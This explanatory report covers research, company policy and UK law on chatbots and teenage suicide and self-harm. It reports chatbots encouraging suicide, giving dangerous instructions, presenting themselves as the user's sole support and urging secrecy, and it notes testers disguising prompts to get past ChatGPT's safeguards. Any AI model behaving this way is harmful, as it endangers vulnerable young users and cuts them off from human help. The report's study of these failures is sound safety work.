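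A chatbot that stops recommending outside help isn't encouraging self-harm by doing so, and the Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe. Repeating the recommendation isn't obviously better, since only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the person from seeking it. The more troubling finding is that the chatbots that stopped recommending other people sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which may teach a lonely teenager to rely on a chatbot instead of people.

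Chatbots still have a serious weakness in responding to problems that users reveal gradually. Peart and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, worked with three mental health support workers to script an everyday conversation containing five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When the hints were spread out, Claude Opus 5, the best of six models, met the support workers' standard in 87% of conversations. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met it in only 3–6%, compared with 26–59% when the same hints came in one message. Failing meant showing too little concern, which is much less serious than encouraging self-harm, but a chatbot that fails this way could miss a suicidal teenager who never uses the word "suicide".

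*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues) provides the most direct evidence from 2026 on whether chatbots encourage self-harm and suicide. Researchers from Singapore's communications regulator and the safety group FAR.AI had software play six people in suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations with chatbots. Another model checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, ranging from shaming the user to giving dangerous instructions. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances.

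| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Some of the nine behaviours, such as minimising a problem, fall well short of encouragement. But when the simulated user was planning suicide, 170 of 240 conversations with companion apps included glorification, a push towards action or dangerous instructions, all of which are clearly encouragement. The "Therapist" character did no better than the bully, which suggests that a reassuring label offers no protection.

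The results call for caution because an OpenAI model graded the conversations, and human experts checked the definitions of the behaviours but not the model's verdicts. The simulated users also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, which may have affected models trained mainly on other kinds of English. Neither limitation seems likely to explain the wide gap between Character.AI and Claude. Grok's result also shows that the division between companion and general-purpose chatbots is a rough guide to safety at best.

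### How many young people use chatbots for support?

Eight in ten UK children and two-thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026). Both groups use them for companionship as well as practical tasks.

Fewer young people use chatbots for mental health support. For *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, the Youth Endowment Fund surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales and found that 25% had used a chatbot in this way in the past year, including 38% of victims of serious violence. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 14% reported self-harm in the previous year, and 12% reported suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues estimate that nearly one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States use chatbots for mental health advice.

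In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* put that at about 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The estimate covers all ages, and OpenAI says the software behind it has difficulty detecting such rare conversations.

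None of these figures measures how many people chatbots have harmed. The user figures include teenagers who ask ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam as well as those who receive dangerous replies. It would also be wrong to multiply OpenAI's 1.2 million by the 9% of test conversations in which the updated GPT-5 broke the rules, because the company chose difficult conversations for the test.

In a survey that asked 3,466 American adolescents directly about encouragement, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Younger adolescents reported this more often. These figures are too large to dismiss, but they depend on what each teenager understood by "encouraged", and self-reports can't show what the chatbot wrote. A survey that also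 collected the conversations, with consent, would be far more informative.

### The people who say a chatbot helped

In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used an early version of the chatbot Replika. Thirty said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Peart and colleagues cite a late 2025 Mental Health UK poll of 2,000 adults, 37% of whom had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of those users, a fifth (roughly 150 people) said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9% (nearly 70) said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Neither group can know what would have happened otherwise, and the poll couldn't include anyone who had died. Chatbots could also help many people and still have a defect that endangers others.

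People turn to chatbots because they are private, free or cheap, and available at any hour. People with experience of suicide or self-harm who advise Samaritans said that chatbots can feel less judgmental than a person, and that some people find them "better than nothing" out of hours. Anyone who would rather write than speak can email Samaritans at jo@samaritans.org, but a reply may take several days, while a chatbot replies in seconds.

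Samaritans accept these benefits but have "serious concerns" about safety. They want to keep emotionally responsive companion chatbots away from under-18s, and they worry that simulated intimacy could delay a young person from telling somebody. They also warn that people attached to a chatbot may suffer if a company suddenly removes it.

Chatbots can also fail users by being too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. In a small study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none reported calling the crisis lines the chatbots recommended, and some found the referral distressing.

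### How many deaths would involve a chatbot anyway?

If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and teenagers who die by suicide used them as much as other teenagers do, about 80 of every 100 British teenagers who died by suicide would still have been chatbot users, based on Ofcom's figure. About 25 would have turned to one for mental health support in the previous year, based on the Youth Endowment Fund's figure.

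The second number is probably too low, because teenagers in trouble look for support more often. If they behaved like the victims of serious violence in the survey, it would be 38. American figures are similar. A 2025 Pew survey, cited in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 64% of teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. So even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, more than a quarter of American teenagers who died by suicide would have been daily users.

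Finding ChatGPT on the phone of a teenager who has died is therefore almost no evidence of what caused the death. The number of such cases will also rise as more teenagers start using chatbots, whether or not the products are dangerous. But the calculation concerns only who used the product, so it can't account for a transcript in which a chatbot urges a person towards suicide. It also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If they endangered some teenagers and protected an equal number, the total number of deaths would stay the same.

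### What would show cause?

Researchers could compare teenagers who died by suicide with similar teenagers who didn't. If 50 of every 100 who died had confided in a chatbot, against 25 of every 100 in the comparison group, the odds of having confided would be three times as high among those who died. But despair might have led them both to chatbots and to suicide. This is a real possibility, because the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

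A better study would recruit teenagers before they became heavy users, record their mental health and follow them for several years. Researchers would need their conversations as well as their hours of use, because an hour with a chatbot that urges a call to a parent is very different from an hour with one that urges secrecy. They would also have to count suicidal thoughts, hospital treatment for self-harm and requests for help, because only an enormous study would include enough deaths to analyse.

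Company decisions may also create natural experiments. Character.AI stopped under-18s from talking to its characters, so researchers could compare what happened to users just below the age limit and users just above it, who kept access. However, many of the younger users may have moved to other apps or lied about their age.

It would be unethical to assign teenagers to a chatbot known to encourage suicide, but a trial could compare two reasonable ways of responding to a person who refuses a crisis line and measure which leads more people to accept help.

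As of August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues had found no study that followed young people forward in time to measure how chatbots affect their suicide risk. The closest experiments measured loneliness and willingness to ask a chatbot for advice. Peart and colleagues describe a four-week trial with 981 participants in which those who used a chatbot more each day reported greater loneliness, though lonely people may have used it more. They also cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which participants given a deliberately sycophantic chatbot became nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This is evidence for one step in the argument, that people come to rely more on a chatbot that agrees with them, but the participants were adults who had not been selected for being at risk.

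## How have companies and UK authorities responded?

Since late 2024, Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta have tightened their rules for teenagers, mostly by limiting who can talk to a chatbot or what it will discuss. The companies can change these policies. In February 2026, the UK government promised binding rules, and Parliament has since given ministers powers to make them, but most of the rules still appear to be pending.

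### Character.AI

In the weeks after Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI promised a separate, more cautious model for under-18s, a reminder after an hour's use, and messages pointing users to a crisis line when they wrote about suicide or self-harm. In 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters. The email did not include the conversations, and the teenager had to set it up by entering a parent's email address, so it did little to stop teenagers from hiding their use of the app from their parents.

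On 25 November 2025 the company went much further and ended open-ended chat for under-18s, who could still use its characters to make videos. It told the BBC it was responding to "reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents". Burrows complained that it had taken "sustained pressure" to get this far and said the firm seemed to be "choosing to act now before regulators make them". Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, described the change as a continuation of existing policy. He said the company had taken an "aggressive" approach to safety, which he called "a moving target".

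Anand's account is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation, in which it credits outsiders. But a responsible firm would also act before a regulator forced it to, so the timing doesn't prove why the company acted.

The ban relies on age checks, which Character.AI said it would improve, but a teenager can still borrow an adult's account or move to another app. The ban's future also depends on who buys the company, since a new owner could let teenagers back into the chats. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists an auction on 1 December and a court hearing on the sale on 3 and 4 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have tried to block the sale and say 2.1 million of the American accounts involved belong to minors.

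### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its main changes in early September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. It said it would send the most distressing conversations to more capable models, whatever the user's age, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*. This works only if the software notices the distress, and chatbots are still poor at that when users reveal it gradually.

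OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of that month. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if OpenAI thinks the teenager may be at risk of self-harm. The parent can't read the conversations. The teenager can refuse the link, end it (which notifies the parent) or open a second account.

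In January 2026, OpenAI began to introduce age prediction, which is meant to protect teenagers whose parents never link an account. The software estimates whether someone is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and applies stricter settings if so. Adults it misjudges can prove their age, but teenagers have no reason to correct it if it takes them for adults.

In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested accounts set up for teenagers. Tech Times UK reported that ChatGPT gave harmful replies to 82% of prompts once the researchers had disguised them to get round its safeguards, and that its alerts to parents were inconsistent across four countries. The 82% figure isn't limited to self-harm. The unreliable alerts may matter more, because a parent who receives no alert could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

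### Meta and the letter to Ofcom

At the end of August 2025, Meta said its chatbots would stop talking to teenagers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and direct them to expert resources instead. It also temporarily limited which chatbots teenagers could use. In the BBC's *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*, Burrows called it "astounding" that Meta had released chatbots that could put young people at risk. He welcomed the new measures but said "robust safety testing should take place before products are put on the market". Meta replied that it had "built protections for teens into our AI products from the start" and called the changes "an extra precaution".

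In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but let them keep using its general assistant. A teenager who has given Meta a false date of birth may escape both the suspension and the rule on forbidden subjects. The rule also has a drawback, since a teenager who has finally told someone, even a chatbot, may take a change of subject as a rejection. Whether they do depends largely on how kindly the chatbot makes the referral.

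Days after Meta's announcement in August, the Molly Rose Foundation asked Ofcom to investigate the company. Ian Russell, Molly's father and the charity's chair of trustees, signed the letter to Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes. De Wolfe's *Molly Rose Foundation flags Meta's 'astounding' failure to protect children* includes the full letter.

Russell argued that Meta had probably breached section 11 of the Online Safety Act. Platforms had until 24 July 2025 to complete a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to children, but Meta's chatbot guidelines, which a spokesperson later called a mistake, were still in effect several weeks after that. Russell said a proper assessment would have identified risks the company was "now rushing to close". He also pointed out that Ofcom had opened more than 40 investigations, none into a large platform.

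Russell inferred the failure from Meta's guidelines and did not quote the assessment. Meta might have identified the risk and accepted it, though that would not be a much better defence. The law is a bigger problem. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that social media companies have to act on content their users generate, but that a company's own chatbot output is not user-generated. Meta may therefore have had to consider its chatbots when assessing risk without having a clear duty to change what they wrote.

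### Did the companies wait for harm?

The timing of Meta's changes fits Burrows' charge best. In mid-August 2025 Reuters reported the leaked guidelines and a US senator opened an investigation. On 28 August Common Sense Media (2025) published tests in which Meta's chatbots readily promoted suicide and self-harm, and it recommended that nobody under 18 use them. Meta announced its changes the next day.

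Character.AI responded similarly but more slowly. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother sued the company eight months later. Character.AI introduced its main safety features after the lawsuit and banned teenage chat a year later. The company already had some protections, but it kept open-ended chat available to children until the ban.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. Adam died in April 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls only after his parents sued in August. But the BBC noted that the company had announced changes to encourage healthier use of ChatGPT earlier that month, when it may not have known about Adam.

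The dates therefore support the charge that the companies made their biggest changes after public criticism or legal action, but they don't rule out earlier testing. In June 2025, a product failed Meta's internal testing, and Meta says it never launched it. If that is true, Meta did roughly what Burrows wants companies to do.

### Which chatbots does the Online Safety Act cover?

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services that let people share content with each other. In November 2024, after Sewell's death and the discovery of the bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explained how the Act applied to chatbots. The Act covers services where users can share a chatbot's output with each other or make chatbots for others to use, as on Character.AI. It also covers chatbots that search more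 than one website or database, and it requires effective age checks for any chatbot that can generate pornography.

The Online Safety Act doesn't cover some private conversations with chatbots. In April 2025, Ofcom's Mark Bunting told MPs that the Act probably doesn't apply when a person is simply talking to a chatbot, LBC reported. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) later stated that a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

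Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act may not cover a chatbot's harmful reply even when it covers the service. Ofcom's letter had treated everything a user-made chatbot writes as user-generated content, but the Act defines such content as something other users may encounter, and no other user encounters a private chat. ChatGPT is a search service because it can search the web, but the duties on search services apply to search results, so they may not cover what ChatGPT writes when a teenager says they feel hopeless.

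If Rei-Anderson is right, the gap is wider than Ofcom suggested and includes conversations like Sewell's and Adam's. Under Ofcom's reading, the law would at least cover Character.AI. No court appears to have ruled on which reading is correct.

### Illegal content and content harmful to children

The Online Safety Act requires services to protect users of all ages from illegal content, including material that encourages or assists suicide. Lewis Silkin's *Happy birthday to the Online Safety Act* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the government also moved to make encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence, which requires companies to search for and remove such material.

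Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide or self-harm, even if publishing it is not a crime.

This distinction is especially important for chatbots because the English offences of encouraging suicide and serious self-harm require intent, which software doesn't have. A message that would be criminal from a malicious stranger might therefore not be illegal content when a chatbot writes it. Stephenson Harwood describes some chatbot material that encourages self-harm or suicide as "dangerous – but not illegal". A duty limited to illegal content could miss many of the replies Burrows is worried about, and replies that merely validate despair may fall outside both sets of duties.

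### The new laws of 2026

Keir Starmer's government said in February 2026 that it would make every chatbot provider comply with the Act's duties on illegal content, after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made sexual images of people without their consent. Ofcom was investigating the social network X, where people used Grok, but Rei-Anderson notes that the regulator decided not to investigate xAI, which provides the separate Grok app.

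Burrows welcomed this as a "downpayment" but wanted a new Online Safety Act. According to the UK Government, he said families could see safety improvements, including action on chatbots, "within months".

The House of Lords wanted a tougher law and voted on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law in late April, lets ministers do that by regulation.

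The power lets ministers impose duties on any internet service that can generate AI content, including services based abroad, and authorise Ofcom to fine those services. Ministers can also rewrite the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots, which might resolve the problem of intent. But they can use the power only against illegal AI content and the use of AI to commit or assist serious listed crimes.

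This power has been in force since April, but it places no duty on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them. Ministers have until 31 December 2026 to either publish draft regulations or report on their progress, so the "within months" timeline was too optimistic for chatbots.

Another part of the same Act could improve the evidence about deaths. When coroners in England and Wales investigate a child's death, the Act requires them in most cases to notify Ofcom within five working days, so that Ofcom can order companies to keep records of the child's internet use. This duty did not take effect when the Act passed.

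A second law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features, whether or not the content is illegal. In its June 2026 progress statement, the government said it would use this power to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and to stop other chatbots from offering them features for sexually explicit chat or role-play. Companies would have to check users' ages.

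This would address some of what happened to Sewell and the British boy, whose conversations became sexual, but it would have made no difference to Adam, who began by asking about homework. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports another criticism, that the plan misses general companion apps, where users can become dependent on characters they created.

In July the government moved closer to addressing Burrows' concern. It promised regular breaks for under-18s using chatbots and measures against services that give "dangerous, misleading, or unverified mental health advice", according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026). It might also ban chatbots that pose a serious threat to children. How much this achieves will depend on how the government distinguishes a mental health service from ChatGPT, which gives such advice among many other things.

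In its July 2026 response, the government said it would put regulations on social media before Parliament by the end of the year and introduce the others, including those on chatbots, within a year (by July 2027). The law sets a deadline only for the first regulations, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The government plans to meet that deadline with the social media rules, so the July 2027 date for the chatbot rules is only a ministerial promise.

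The new Act that Burrows wants would take even longer. In its consultation response, the Molly Rose Foundation asks for a general duty of care towards users, a wider scope that includes children's wellbeing, and rules that judge companies by outcomes. A duty of care suits chatbots better than a list of forbidden content, because it could cover a harmful pattern of replies even when no single message breaks a rule. Rei-Anderson agrees that effective regulation needs a deeper rethink, but warns that extending the current Act could push companies to monitor private conversations and could make open-source models harder to share.

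### Would age limits make teenagers safer?

When Character.AI shut teenagers out, smaller developers built services to attract them and advertised on social media. CMS says such services are cheap to run and generally far less safe, but it doesn't say how many teenagers moved to them. Character.AI's characters did so badly in the 2026 tests by Singapore's regulator and FAR.AI that teenagers who left without seeking a replacement were probably better off. But those who cared most about their characters seem the most likely to have looked for one.

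Age limits can also take away something useful. Some young people told the government's consultation that AI tools had supported them through tough times. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, worked with an advisory group aged 16 to 24, many of whom turned to AI because it felt less risky than telling a parent, teacher or doctor. A ban would not make those conversations any easier. (Anyone under 19 in the UK can call Childline free on 0800 1111.)

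The same group thought romantic chatbots could be harmful but were unlikely to feature in their own or their friends' lives. They worried more about relying on AI for emotional support and trusting answers that sound expert. The group is small and made up of volunteers, and the teenagers most attached to a companion chatbot may be the least likely to join an advisory panel. Still, their concerns match Adam's case better than the government's June plan does. Reinecke and colleagues would restrict human-like and attention-seeking design for under-16s in every kind of AI system. They also find it odd that a 17-year-old may legally have sex but could not role-play romance with a chatbot.

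Burrows' charity opposes a blanket social media ban for under-16s, partly because most Australian children under 16 kept their access after a similar ban, and partly because children who are breaking a rule may be less willing to tell an adult when something goes wrong. When Starmer announced the British ban, Burrows said he had "abdicated responsibility", according to Campaign's *Social media ban for U16s ‘will fail’ says online safety advocate* (2026).

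But the charity does support a properly enforced minimum age of 13 for social media and restrictions on high-risk features, which it says include AI chatbots. It can welcome Character.AI's decision without contradicting itself because the company removed one dangerous feature and left the rest of the service open to teenagers. The argument about disclosure also applies to chatbots, though, because a 14-year-old who has lied about their age to use a companion app has another reason to hide a frightening conversation.

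The government already has a model for regulating chatbot design. According to CMS, under Department for Education standards for AI products in schools, developers should not imply that a chatbot has emotions or cultivate a personal relationship with the user. They should also avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand" and "You shouldn't mention this to anyone else", which are close to what ChatGPT wrote to Adam. The standards are intended for companies that supply schools and colleges, and don't cover the chatbot a pupil opens at home.
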